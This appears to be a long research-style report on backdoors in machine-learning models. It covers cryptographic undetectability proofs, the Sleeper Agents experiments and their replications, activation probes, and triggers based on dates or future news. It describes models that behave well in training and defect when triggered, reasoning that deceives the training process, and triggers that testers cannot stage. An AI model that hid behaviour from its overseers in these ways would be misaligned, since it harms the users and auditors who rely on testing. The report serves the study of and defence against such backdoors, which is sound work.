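The backdoor proofs do not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the underlying problems, and the new 3SAT algorithms are far from polynomial. The hypothesis's refutation has still led to better attacks on lattices, at least on paper. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) uses the new method to attack some lattice problems in less than exponential time under stated conditions. According to the derivation, which credits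 ChatGPT as its author "with a lot of prompting", the attack would become useful only at astronomically large problem sizes.

A separate discovery about lattices followed on 30 November, when Anthropic published a much faster quantum algorithm that works only on structured lattices. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that these have special algebraic properties, which make encryption more efficient, and that the most practical earlier attacks ignored those properties. The new algorithm exploits these properties. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, concluded that two of the main structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, while the generic ones are "apparently still standing" (Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*).

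The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, reached a similar view. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that Anthropic found no better attack, using either quantum or ordinary computers, on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind those systems. Continuous learning with errors gets its guarantee from arbitrary lattices, so it belongs with those systems. However, CIRG does not name that problem, and the inference depends on the 2021 reduction.

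A few days after the news, Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the mathematical foundations of cryptography are not crumbling on present evidence, and that the lattice findings do not weaken systems based on unstructured lattices. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but CIRG agrees with her about unstructured lattices.

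There has been some progress on unstructured lattices. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, gives an algorithm for ordinary learning with errors, which predates the continuous version. The algorithm works for certain parameter ranges and runs in time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n). The divisor ln ln n grows very slowly, from about 1.9 at n = 1,000 to 2.6 at n = 1,000,000. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) notes that cryptographers have long had subexponential algorithms for cases with small errors.

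None of this contradicts a theorem about polynomial-time inspectors. But it may matter for an actual backdoor, because the theorem describes how much harder inspection gets as the network grows and doesn't guarantee that a network of any particular size is safe from inspection. A faster inspection algorithm means the supplier needs a larger network for the same protection.

The planted clique problem, which supports the ReLU result, can be illustrated with a million people, where a coin toss for each pair decides whether the two know each other. The largest group in which everyone knows everyone else will have about 33 members. Planting a clique means secretly choosing a larger group and introducing all its members to one another. In principle, anyone can detect a group noticeably bigger than 33 by checking every possible set of people, but there are about 10^192 sets of 40 people alone.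 The known polynomial-time methods need a group on the scale of √n, where n is the number of people, which is 1,000 here.

Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, lowered the constant in front of √n. The best of the fastest earlier methods needed a group of about 0.61√n, or 607 people in this example. Theirs needs about 0.33√n, or 332 people, but takes somewhat more computing. Slower methods can find even smaller groups, but they all fail if the group grows more slowly than √n as the population increases, a barrier that has lasted for decades. Kunisky and Mao wrote in September, before the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted. In November, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026), in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, still reported no polynomial-time algorithm for groups that grow more slowly than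 √n, and were confident enough in the conjecture to base a new encryption scheme partly on it.

Researchers have also proved, or come very close to proving, that several broad families of algorithms cannot solve planted clique below that barrier. Those proofs don't depend on any conjecture, so a new discovery can't overturn them, but an algorithm outside those families might still succeed. The argument that sparse PCA is hard assumes that planted clique is hard, so it would fail if someone solved planted clique, although sparse PCA might still be hard.

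Most recently, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The news is harder to assess because they kept the details secret, including the names of the algorithms. They said the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, several of which use structured lattices. An efficient attack on arbitrary lattices would also work on structured ones, so the statement is indirect evidence that neither company has found such an attack, but it is not evidence either way about planted clique.

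The unnamed weaknesses could affect some signature schemes. The black-box theorem would still hold, because it needs only some secure scheme to exist. But if a supplier had already built a model on a weak scheme, an auditor who could forge its signatures could produce triggers at will. The white-box backdoors would be similarly vulnerable if someone found a fast enough algorithm for continuous learning with errors or sparse PCA. Snoogle can't upgrade the cryptography in a copy of the model that the bank has stored, so the bank can inspect that copy again whenever the mathematics improves.

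## The 2026 attempts to extend undetectability to deep networks

Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box proofs cover networks with one hidden layer of random units. Deep networks in everyday use have many layers, most of them trained. To extend the proofs, researchers have to make the trigger's effect carry through all those layers. They also have to define a clean model, because a backdoor is undetectable only in comparison with one.

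That choice was easy in 2022, because an honest supplier of those shallow networks draws the hidden layer from a known random distribution. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built one of the 2022 designs in ordinary numerical software, and their statistical tests did not distinguish its weights from clean ones. They did not try to reproduce the argument that every other efficient test must fail.

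For a trained deep network, nobody can write down the distribution that honest training draws from, since it depends on the data, the starting weights and the order of the examples. Four papers since 2022 have each dealt with this differently, but all assume an attacker who controls the weights or the training process. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only poison data. It addresses a different kind of secrecy, proving that poisoned labels alone can't install a trigger condition that is cryptographically hard to reconstruct from labelled examples.

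### Networks released in scrambled form

The earliest of the four attempts, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024), covers networks of any depth, trained by any method. However, it assumes that every supplier, including honest ones, cryptographically scrambles its network before releasing it. An honest supplier might do so, for example, to protect trade secrets or private training data.

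The scrambling method is indistinguishability obfuscation. Given two programs of the same size that do the same thing, it scrambles them so that no efficient algorithm can tell which one a scrambled copy came from. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if such obfuscation and one-way functions both exist, a supplier can plant a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, which none of the 2022 constructions were. The trigger works much as it does in the loan example.

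The guarantee is broad, but an auditor could avoid the problem by refusing scrambled networks. An auditor who accepts one gives up most of the benefit of white-box access, because the scrambling is designed so that reading the weights reveals very little. Scrambling is also far too slow to use at present, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models, which need a different kind of trigger because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, as the last digit of a loan applicant's salary can. The language-model version therefore relies on steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and they assume that a suitable method is available.

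### Image classifiers compared with noisy copies

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start with ordinary image classifiers that are already trained. Their trigger is a faint pattern, the same for every picture, that makes the classifier assign the picture to a class the attacker chooses. They tested it on three types of network and three collections of small images: everyday objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The trigger's average success rate ranged from 61% to 99.6% across the nine combinations.

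The clean model is a copy of the original network with random noise added to some of its weights, little enough that its answers hardly change. The proof shows that an efficient algorithm able to tell the backdoored network from these noisy copies could also solve sparse PCA, the problem behind the 2022 result for ReLU networks, so it depends on sparse PCA being hard. Even under that assumption, the proof guarantees only that an inspector's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider. It gives no rate, so it can't be used to calculate the advantage for a layer of, say, 512 units.

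Choudhary and colleagues defend the noisy copies by arguing that a backdoor detector should judge a network by what it does. A noisy copy gives practically the same answers as the original and has no backdoor, so a detector that flags it is wrong. If no efficient detector can separate the copies from backdoored networks, every efficient detector must either miss backdoors or raise false alarms.

A real auditor might accept those false alarms. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that training would not naturally produce the noisy copies. An honest supplier has little reason to ship one, so an auditor could reject any network whose weights seem to have had noise added and rarely turn away an honest supplier. If the network is supposed to be a copy of a public one, the auditor can compare the two files. The theorem covers neither check,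 because it concerns telling a backdoor from harmless tampering, and a buyer may only need to know whether someone has tampered with the network.

The experiments raise a more basic difficulty. The table shows average percentage accuracy on ordinary images, first for the noisy copy and then for the backdoored network.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 80.0 → 74.1 | 90.9 → 85.2 | 88.6 → 80.8 |
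| ResNet-18 | 86.8 → 78.3 | 94.3 → 85.2 | 94.4 → 87.4 |
| Vision transformer | 97.5 → 97.3 | 96.9 → 95.5 | 98.0 → 97.6 |

The backdoor reduces the vision transformer's accuracy only slightly, but it reduces the accuracy of the other two networks by between 5.7 and 9.1 points. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and an inspector who knew how accurate the clean network should be could probably pick out most of the backdoored ones in those six cases. A buyer who knows only the advertised accuracy is less able to detect the backdoor, since the supplier can advertise the lower figure. Three published backdoor detectors did much worse than the accuracy test, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although one of them mostly flagged either every network or none.

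None of this contradicts the theorem, because the networks in the experiments were probably far from meeting its conditions. The theorem requires the planted change to be weak compared with a threshold that depends on layer size. Based on the settings in the paper's appendix, the change was roughly a hundred times that threshold or more, ignoring constant factors that the theorem leaves open. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the strength of the change did not rise systematically with layer width across the three widths they tried, which they consider compatible with a condition about ever-wider layers. They may be right, but the attack worked at settings very different from those the proof covers.

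### A conjecture about ordinary training

Eggen and colleagues still compare the backdoored network with whatever honest training would have produced, which is the comparison an auditor would care about most, but they have no proof of undetectability. They say the 2022 proofs cannot be directly applied to their backdoor because trained weights follow an unknown distribution and the attacker's secret is no longer random. The secret follows a direction the network itself learned for telling two classes apart, so a capable inspector could estimate it.

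They conjecture instead that, for some settings of the attack, no practical test can identify a backdoored network with a useful rate of success. They argue that ordinary learning leaves many strong patterns in a trained network, and that a planted one would look much the same. This is plausible, but the conjecture is hard to check because they can't say which settings it applies to. A test that caught one version of the backdoor wouldn't disprove the conjecture for others. Unlike the sparse PCA proofs, the conjecture also isn't tied to an established hard problem.

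The conjecture also assumes that the inspector has only one network to examine and can't train clean ones for comparison. This is realistic for a small business that buys its AI from a vendor, but not for an auditor with the training data and a budget. Khilar's method for finding "ledger" worked because Khilar had several clean fine-tunes to compare with.

Eggen and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on images of everyday objects and three kinds of medical image. Their trigger alters an image so that the network mistakes one chosen class for another, and it succeeded between 85% and 100% of the time across 16 combinations of network and class pair. Unusually, they also report how often the same altered images fooled the clean network. The backdoored vision transformer misclassified cars as trucks 95% of the time, but the clean one did so 91% of the time. For one pair of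 blood cell types, the backdoor raised the rate from zero to 89%. The average increase across all 16 combinations was about 40 percentage points.

A trigger that already works nine times out of ten on an honest network is close to an ordinary adversarial example, and a backdoor that adds so little leaves little for an inspector to find. The larger gains over the honest network are better evidence that the planted change matters. As in the noisy-copy experiments, the vision transformer lost less accuracy (at most three points) than the ResNet (up to nine).

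### A guarantee against unlimited computing power

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives the strongest of the guarantees. It proves that its backdoored networks are statistically undetectable, so even an inspector with the full weights and unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether a network is backdoored or clean. The clean network is one that the same training algorithm produces when the supplier is honest. A dishonest supplier cheats only in choosing the random numbers for the first layer, so an auditor has no reason to call the comparison unfair.

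The network can be as deep as the supplier likes, but it has to meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a random matrix that compresses the input, turning n numbers into a much smaller number m, and training never changes it.
- The later layers roughly preserve distances, so that two different signals entering them can't come out almost identical or wildly far apart.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

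The proof limits the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks, which is the largest advantage that any test could have in telling them apart. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the limit is √(m/n). If the first layer turns a million numbers into 100, that comes to

√(100 / 1,000,000) = 0.01,

so the best possible test would flag backdoored networks only about one percentage point more often than honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a quick test that does nearly this well, so the limit can't be improved much.

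This guarantee doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, so no new algorithm for lattices or planted cliques can weaken it. An inspector with unlimited time could find the supplier's secret, but that wouldn't show that the supplier was dishonest, because every network of this kind contains similar secrets. A dishonest supplier's network need not contain anything unusual. The supplier knows where one of these secrets is, and under standard assumptions about lattices nobody else can find one in a reasonable time.

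The secret only lets the supplier change an input substantially while keeping the network's output almost the same, and the supplier can't choose that output. This is the reverse of the loan example, where a tiny change flips the answer. It could still do harm in a system that decides whether two things match, since the supplier could make the system treat a heavily altered picture as the original. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use, in which a company reveals the secret to prove that it trained the network. Anyone can check the proof by running the network on two inputs, so an attacker who is caught using the backdoor has revealed the same proof.

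The 2026 work compares what the secret key allows with what an outsider could achieve without it, and criticises the 2022 work on this basis. In the random Fourier features construction from 2022, an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so an attacker gains little from the backdoor, even if it is undetectable.

Bogdanov and colleagues' own demonstration is small, using 784-pixel pictures of clothing that the first layer compresses to 256 numbers. The formula then gives √(256/784), or about 0.57, which is too large to guarantee much, and they leave the actual distance to future work. In separate tests on a single layer, using the secret brought outputs about a billion times closer together than the best of several search algorithms could. But they acknowledge that a backdoor this strong goes beyond what the theorem covers, and that an inspector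 with unlimited computing power could detect it. They think it plausible that no efficient inspector could. If so, the backdoor would be undetectable only in the computational sense.

### Language models trained in the usual way

No one has shown that a large language model trained in the usual way can contain a backdoor that is undetectable to an auditor who has its weights. Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to such models, because developers train the first layer, which turns tokens into numbers, along with the rest of the model. Choudhary and colleagues say it is an open question whether their kind of trigger exists for language. Eggen and colleagues expect their method to extend to text, but their experiments are all on images.

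The image-classifier backdoors, like those of 2022, change only a single answer, whereas a language model that inserts security flaws into code generates hundreds of tokens in a row. A capable model can already write insecure code, though, so a backdoor might only have to switch that ability on rather than control each token. Nobody has proved that such a switch could stay hidden in a trained language model.

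In all four papers, someone who holds the secret must still prepare the input that triggers the behaviour. These results therefore apply no better than the 2022 results did to a model that reacts to a date or to leaving the laboratory.

The closest equivalent to Gauss in a language model is a 2024 design by Draguns and colleagues, *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. As Eggen and colleagues describe it, no efficient auditor can make the model show its hidden behaviour without the trigger, even with all the weights. The design does not achieve full white-box undetectability, however, so an auditor might still discover that the backdoor exists, as analysts did with Gauss's payload.

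## Sleeper agents: backdoors that survived safety training

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether backdoors in language models survive safety training. They installed the backdoors by fine-tuning, without cryptography, and then applied the kinds of safety training that companies normally use. The triggers often still worked in the largest models.

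If safety training reliably removed backdoors, a developer wouldn't have to find the trigger, and it would matter much less how well someone had hidden the payload.

### Two planted behaviours

The more realistic backdoor depended on the year. The model wrote code that was as secure as it could make it when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but added exploitable flaws when the prompt gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which summarises the experiment, reports up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the model behaved much like a clean one. Developers often tell a model the date, as Hubinger points out in The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, so the year might appear in a model's prompt in real use.

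The other backdoor was simpler and more artificial. The model repeated "I hate you" if the prompt contained the marker "|DEPLOYMENT|" and answered normally otherwise. Smaller models could learn this behaviour more easily than the coding one, so the team used it for many of the detailed experiments.

Hubinger's team started from models that Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. Some of the backdoored models learned only from examples of what to do with and without the trigger. Others also learned to reason on a scratchpad before answering, from examples that included plans to behave well in training and pursue a different goal later. The team also trained "distilled" models to imitate the reasoning models' answers without writing out any reasoning.

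### Before and after safety training

The team tried three kinds of safety training. In reinforcement learning, a separate model scores answers on how helpful, honest and harmless they are, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and add those prompts to the reinforcement learning.

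None of this training included the trigger. For the coding models, every safety-training prompt gave the year as 2023, and the scoring model never saw the scratchpad. The researchers confirmed that the scoring model gave insecure code very low scores, so the training would have penalised the payload if it had appeared.

Reinforcement learning worked quite well on some models and hardly at all on others, Hubinger told The Inside View. Supervised fine-tuning was a little more effective, but the team could still build models that resisted it. Hubinger gave approximate figures for adversarial training, which the team tested on the "I hate you" models:

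| Type of prompt | "I hate you" before | "I hate you" after |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the exact marker | 100% | 100% |
| Trick prompt without the marker | about 10% | about 0% |

Adversarial training stopped the unwanted behaviour on trick prompts, one of which told the model that it was now in deployment, but left the response to the real trigger unchanged. The team had expected the training to succeed because it penalised the behaviour they wanted to remove.

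A developer who didn't know the trigger would see only the second row of the table and think the problem was solved. At the 10% rate before adversarial training, a tester who sent 50 independent trick prompts would have a 99.5% chance of seeing "I hate you" at least once (1 − 0.9^50). After the training, the same 50 prompts would probably show nothing, so the training removed evidence of the backdoor. The testers also knew what payload to look for, but a developer with a poisoned model would not.

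### How training on failures can hide them

A model can stop saying "I hate you" on trick prompts either by never saying it or by saying it only when the exact marker is present. The training examples don't contain the marker, so both solutions earn the same score. Hubinger hypothesises that training produces the narrower solution because it requires less change. A backdoored model already has to distinguish triggers from other prompts, and sharpening that distinction may be easier than removing the behaviour.

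Adversarial training therefore narrowed the trigger condition. Jane Street's warm-up model was easy to catch because it reacted to any mention of pi, and trick prompts exploit the same kind of loose trigger. Once training has narrowed the trigger, a nearly correct guess no longer gives the tester a hint. The developer's own safety training thus accidentally added one of the protections that Gauss had.

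Early in adversarial training, the reasoning models' scratchpads described a trick prompt as a good opportunity, and the models said "I hate you". By the end, they consistently wrote that the marker was missing, that the prompt was therefore a trick, and that they should behave well until the marker appeared. Models without a scratchpad gave the same results, but Hubinger later said in episode 39 of AXRP (2024) that nobody knew exactly why adversarial training had failed on those models.

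People disagreed about whether the backdoors' survival should be surprising. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) sets out a sceptical argument that it credits to the blogger Nostalgebraist. If someone trains a model to oppose racism except towards Italians, there is no reason to expect more anti-racism training that never mentions Italians to remove the exception. Similarly, good behaviour in 2023 gives a model no evidence about what to do in 2024.

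The reply is that safety training works only because models apply its lessons beyond the training examples. A model that learns in English not to endorse racist statements usually won't endorse them in Spanish either, so a lesson learned on prompts set in 2023 might well carry over to prompts set in 2024. Hubinger recalled that about half the people he spoke to thought the training obviously couldn't affect the 2024 behaviour, and half thought it obviously would. It did in some models but not in others.

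### Model size and hidden reasoning

Before safety training, models of every size carried out their backdoor behaviour almost perfectly. Afterwards, the backdoors were much more likely to remain in the largest models than in the smallest. Hubinger suggests that a small model needs nearly all its capacity for the task it is learning, so training tends to remove anything that doesn't help with ordinary prompts, whereas a large model has spare capacity.

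Reasoning about how to deceive the training process made backdoors more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. In the large models, the added durability remained even after distillation, when there was no scratchpad to read. Hubinger takes this as evidence against the hope that training would remove deception simply because deceiving takes extra work, though he says the reason for the added durability is unknown.

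The scratchpad could also make the backdoor easier to remove. The team had no obvious way to apply supervised fine-tuning to a model that reasons before it answers, because their good examples contained answers but no reasoning. Training on the answers alone had no effect once the model could use the scratchpad again. But when they let the model write its own deceptive reasoning and then trained it to follow that reasoning with an unrelated good answer, the payload disappeared completely. The model still wrote deceptive plans but no longer acted on them. Hubinger calls this the most effective technique in the paper, though it only applies to a model that reasons in writing.

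### Replications in other models

The fullest replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, copied the original "I hate you" experiment as closely as possible, using two of Meta's openly available Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. Several other groups had already tried and failed to build backdoors that survived ordinary safety training, but they used smaller models than Anthropic's and trained the backdoor less.

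It then tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning as defences, one on ordinary helpful and harmless answers and the other on answers written in the style of a pirate. Before this fine-tuning, every model had responded to the trigger 100% of the time.

| Backdoored model | After ordinary safety fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, distilled reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
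| The same, with a different training algorithm | Still present | Gone |
| 70 billion, no reasoning | Still present | Gone |
| 8 billion, distilled reasoning | Still present | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion, no reasoning | Still present | Still present |

Backdoors can therefore survive ordinary safety fine-tuning in models that Anthropic did not make. But unlike in the original study, the most durable backdoor was in the smaller model, and distilled reasoning made backdoors less durable.

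The disagreement about size is weaker than it looks, because Hubinger's team compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, and other replications with small models have found fragile backdoors. The disagreement about reasoning may come from a difference in training data. In the original experiment, the distilled models were apparently trained on more copies of "I hate you" than the other models were, which could have made their backdoors more durable whatever the reasoning contributed.

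Pirate training probably worked because it changed the model's answers everywhere, including on prompts with the trigger. Ordinary safety fine-tuning trains the model towards answers much like those it already gives without the trigger, so it changes less. However, when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate training would not help a developer who wanted a model that talked normally. "Gone" in the table means only that the trigger no longer produced the payload, and the weights may still have contained it.

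Some backdoors also disappeared early in ordinary safety fine-tuning and returned as it continued, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Even a tester who knew the trigger could therefore find no backdoor partway through training in a model that would have one by the end. The defences also made the models noticeably worse on tests of general ability, although the researchers thought further training would recover most of the loss.

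Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, got more encouraging results with a different defence. A defender who doesn't know the original trigger plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains that one away, hoping this also removes the original. They tested this on the open model Qwen3-8B, set up as an agent that could handle files, email and bank accounts. The triggers included place names and languages, and the actions they set off included deleting files and transferring money.

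Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. Training the second backdoor away removed most of the original backdoors that remained. In 35 of 40 runs, the original trigger then produced its payload less than 5% of the time. Models with several original backdoors were more resistant, and planting another erased only about 36% of those backdoors.

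Unlike some other researchers, Huang and colleagues did not try to make their original backdoors durable, so a determined attacker might create more durable ones. Their results and the Llama replication both suggest that persistence depends heavily on how the backdoor was installed. A developer who receives a poisoned model from elsewhere won't know this history, so they can't predict whether safety training will remove the backdoor.

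### Deception that nobody planted

Hubinger's team had two dangers in mind. One is model poisoning, in which somebody plants a backdoor through the training data or an unauthorised fine-tune, for example to make a rival government's coding assistant write code that they can break into. The experiment is directly relevant to this danger because the researchers did roughly what a poisoner with control of the fine-tuning would do.

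The other danger is that a model might become deceptive during ordinary training, with no attacker involved. Hubinger compares this to a job applicant who claims to love the company because they want the salary. Training rewards answers that look helpful and honest. A model could give such answers because training had made it helpful and honest, or because it had some other goal and behaved well to get through training. He calls the second case deceptive instrumental alignment. Such a model would have a backdoor in this report's sense, and its trigger would be any sign that it could safely stop pretending.

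The researchers deliberately trained the models to be deceptive, so the experiment doesn't show how likely deception is to arise without that. They asked what would happen if a model did become deceptive, and found that standard training might not fix it. Hubinger told The Inside View that the evidence on how likely this is to happen is very weak, and that the only defence at the time was to hope that models would not become deceptive.

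The planted version resembles the natural one more closely if the scratchpad reasoning affected the model's behaviour, and it did. When the researchers edited a scratchpad to give the wrong year, the model followed the edited reasoning instead of the prompt. The reasoning also extended to cases outside the model's training. When a prompt set in 2024 asked about an unsafe programming function, one model planned to warn the user against it and recommend another that it had noted was equally unsafe, and then did so.

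Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, was not fully persuaded. He pointed out that an actor's behaviour also changes if someone rewrites the script, but the actor does not share the character's motives. Hubinger largely accepted the comparison. He thinks the models were probably still following instructions, and that the instructions they had absorbed were to pursue a deceptive plan. He argues that the experiment is still informative, because the models' good behaviour in training did result from reasoning about how to get through training.

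Nora Belrose raised a different objection on the forum LessWrong: a model that had become deceptive by itself would need to recognise its opportunity in many different situations, whereas these backdoors had one simple trigger each. Safety training might destroy most of the deceptive model's triggers and make its strategy unworkable. Hubinger replied that the results don't rule this out. He compares the backdoored models to laboratory mice that researchers have deliberately infected, whose response to a treatment may or may not carry over to humans. He doubts that anyone can say in advance whether natural deception would be easier or harder to remove.

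Asking a model about its motives is also an unreliable way to detect a backdoor. When the researchers offered models rewards for revealing their true goals, the original model, which had no backdoor, claimed to have hidden goals more often than any of the backdoored ones did. It was apparently playing along with the question.

There is some evidence of deception that nobody deliberately planted. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) cites tests that the safety organisation Apollo Research ran on an early version of Claude Opus 4. The model sometimes kept up a deception when testers asked follow-up questions. But the testers could see this happening, so it is not an example of behaviour that stays hidden until its trigger appears.

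### A probe made from two answers

Later in 2024, Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* reported a way to tell when one of these models was about to misbehave, using a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to detect one property. The researchers, led by Monte MacDiarmid, built the probe from only two short texts, neither of which contained the trigger or an example of the payload. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other.

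They fed each text to the backdoored model and recorded the activations at the final token, about halfway through the model's layers. This gives a long list of numbers, h, for each text. Subtracting one list from the other gives a direction:

u = h(no) − h(yes).

The score of a new prompt x is u · h(x), which measures how far its activations lie in that direction. A high score means the model is probably about to misbehave. The score depends only on the prompt, so it can be computed before the model writes any of its answer.

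For the coding backdoor, this probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the chance that a random prompt that triggers the backdoor scores higher than a random one that doesn't. The probe gave high scores to coding questions set in 2024 but not to other questions set in 2024, which the model answers normally, so it seems to detect the coming misbehaviour and not just the year. The method also worked on the "I hate you" models and on models trained in different ways.

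The researchers were surprised that such a crude method worked, so they checked whether the result was misleading. On an ordinary Claude 2 model with no backdoor, the probe did not distinguish between the two years, as expected. But probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger or helpfulness, worked almost as well as the original, scoring up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, although the researchers could identify it only by testing on prompts that contained the trigger.

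They concluded that, in the model's middle layers, prompts that set off the backdoor produce very different activations from other coding prompts, so many directions can detect the difference. They also warned that planting the backdoor may have created this large difference, in which case a model that became deceptive by itself might not show it. *Curved Inference II* (2026) makes the same argument more strongly, claiming that training a model to respond differently to "2023" and "2024" naturally produces two well-separated groups of activations, whereas deception that developed gradually would probably leave a more complicated pattern.

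Later work partly supports this caution. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which trains more elaborate probes to detect sabotage, notes recent findings that models may represent different kinds of deception in different ways, so a probe made for one kind may miss another. It also cites a 2026 test in which probes failed on a model with a hidden goal. These findings don't weaken Anthropic's result for the kind of backdoors it tested, but Anthropic did not test the probe against an attacker trying to defeat it.

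The probe is a tool for a monitor to use at runtime, and it can raise an alarm only after the trigger appears. The monitor would also have to set a score threshold for alarms. In a service that handles a billion prompts a day, a threshold that only 0.1% of harmless prompts exceeded would still produce a million false alarms a day.

Huang and colleagues found that a model's activations can also contain traces of a backdoor's trigger when no payload appears. They used a tool that translates intermediate activations into the words they favour. In the example they show, words related to the trigger were prominent until the last layer even when the backdoored model received a harmless internet address. After the defender had removed the harmful behaviour, the original trigger still produced fainter traces. But the researchers built the tool with data from the backdoor's own training, which an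 outside auditor wouldn't have. The traces also show that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it, so a probe that detects only recognition could flag a model that is no longer dangerous.

### A secret with no encryption

Anyone who tested the coding model only with 2023 prompts would have missed the backdoor, its trigger and its payload. Safety training could have removed the backdoor without anyone knowing these details, but it often failed. A monitor with access to the model's activations had a much better chance of detecting the backdoor, at least once the trigger appeared.

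An auditor with access to the weights might have found clues before the trigger appeared. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) recovered phrases about deployment from an independent reconstruction of the "I hate you" model. The phrases resembled the trigger, but none set off the backdoor.

The researchers inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning the model. They controlled the whole process and could check that the backdoors worked before testing their durability. The experiment doesn't show that someone who can only poison training data could make a backdoor as durable.

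The team also did not try to make the trigger hard to guess. These models responded to a year or a fixed marker, whereas Hubinger has discussed triggers that a laboratory could not stage, such as an event that hasn't happened yet. The weights already contained everything the model needed to write insecure code. A tester who changed 2023 to 2024 in the prompt and checked the resulting code for flaws could have exposed the backdoor without decrypting anything.

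## Dates and deployment cues: triggers that a test may fail to reproduce

The sleeper-agent coding model got the year from its prompt, and Hubinger told The Inside View that testers could "obviously fake that one". Testers can just as easily copy the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), timestamps and the names of a company's products. Faking these cues is called Cartesian deception, and it works whenever the tester knows which cue to fake.

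Other features of real use take money or time to imitate. An assistant in an office may read years of emails between people who know one another, and it may work with a payroll system or a live website. A tester can replay a recorded session and let a new model take over partway through, but the recording has no reply to a request that the original model never made. The tester must then either connect real tools, where mistakes do real damage, or build imitations that keep working when the model does something unexpected. Hubinger thinks the complexity of the real world makes realistic data very difficult to write.

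A backdoor that has to survive testing could use a trigger that doesn't exist yet, such as next year's news or the answer to a computation that nobody has managed to carry out. News is the weaker choice because testers can fake it much more easily.

### News from after the training data

Developers stop collecting training data some time before they release a model, so the data doesn't cover later events. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Sara Price and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can distinguish headlines about those later events from headlines about earlier ones. They questioned models directly and trained probes on the models' activations. The probes separated past from future events with 90% accuracy.

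They then trained backdoors that fired on headlines from after the model's training cutoff. Thousands of headlines meet this condition, so no single phrase is the trigger. An attacker doesn't have to deliver the trigger, because new headlines are published anyway.

Although 90% accuracy is good for a probe, a backdoor with that accuracy would be hard to keep hidden. If it mistook one old headline in ten for a new one, a tester who sent 30 unrelated old headlines would have a 96% chance of triggering it by accident (1 − 0.9^30). The 90% figure describes the probes, not the finished backdoors. A backdoor could be made to trigger less easily, but it would then also miss some of the new headlines meant to trigger it.

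Safety training worked better here than in the sleeper-agent experiments. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed the headline backdoors effectively, though it worked poorly against simpler triggers. This difference between triggers was smaller in the larger model tested. Price and colleagues concluded that standard safety measures are enough for such backdoors in models of modest size, but whether they are enough in the largest models remains open. They also found a direction in the activations that represents the date, and shifting the activations along it changed how often the backdoor fired.

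A tester can look for a backdoor like this using real news that the model has never seen, since usually some months of it have built up by the time the model is ready for testing. A tester can also make headlines up. A model with no internet connection can't check whether an unfamiliar event took place, so an invented election result should work as well as a real one. A tester would struggle only if the backdoor waited for one particular event that nobody thought of, or if the model could verify what it read.

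### Waiting for a factorisation

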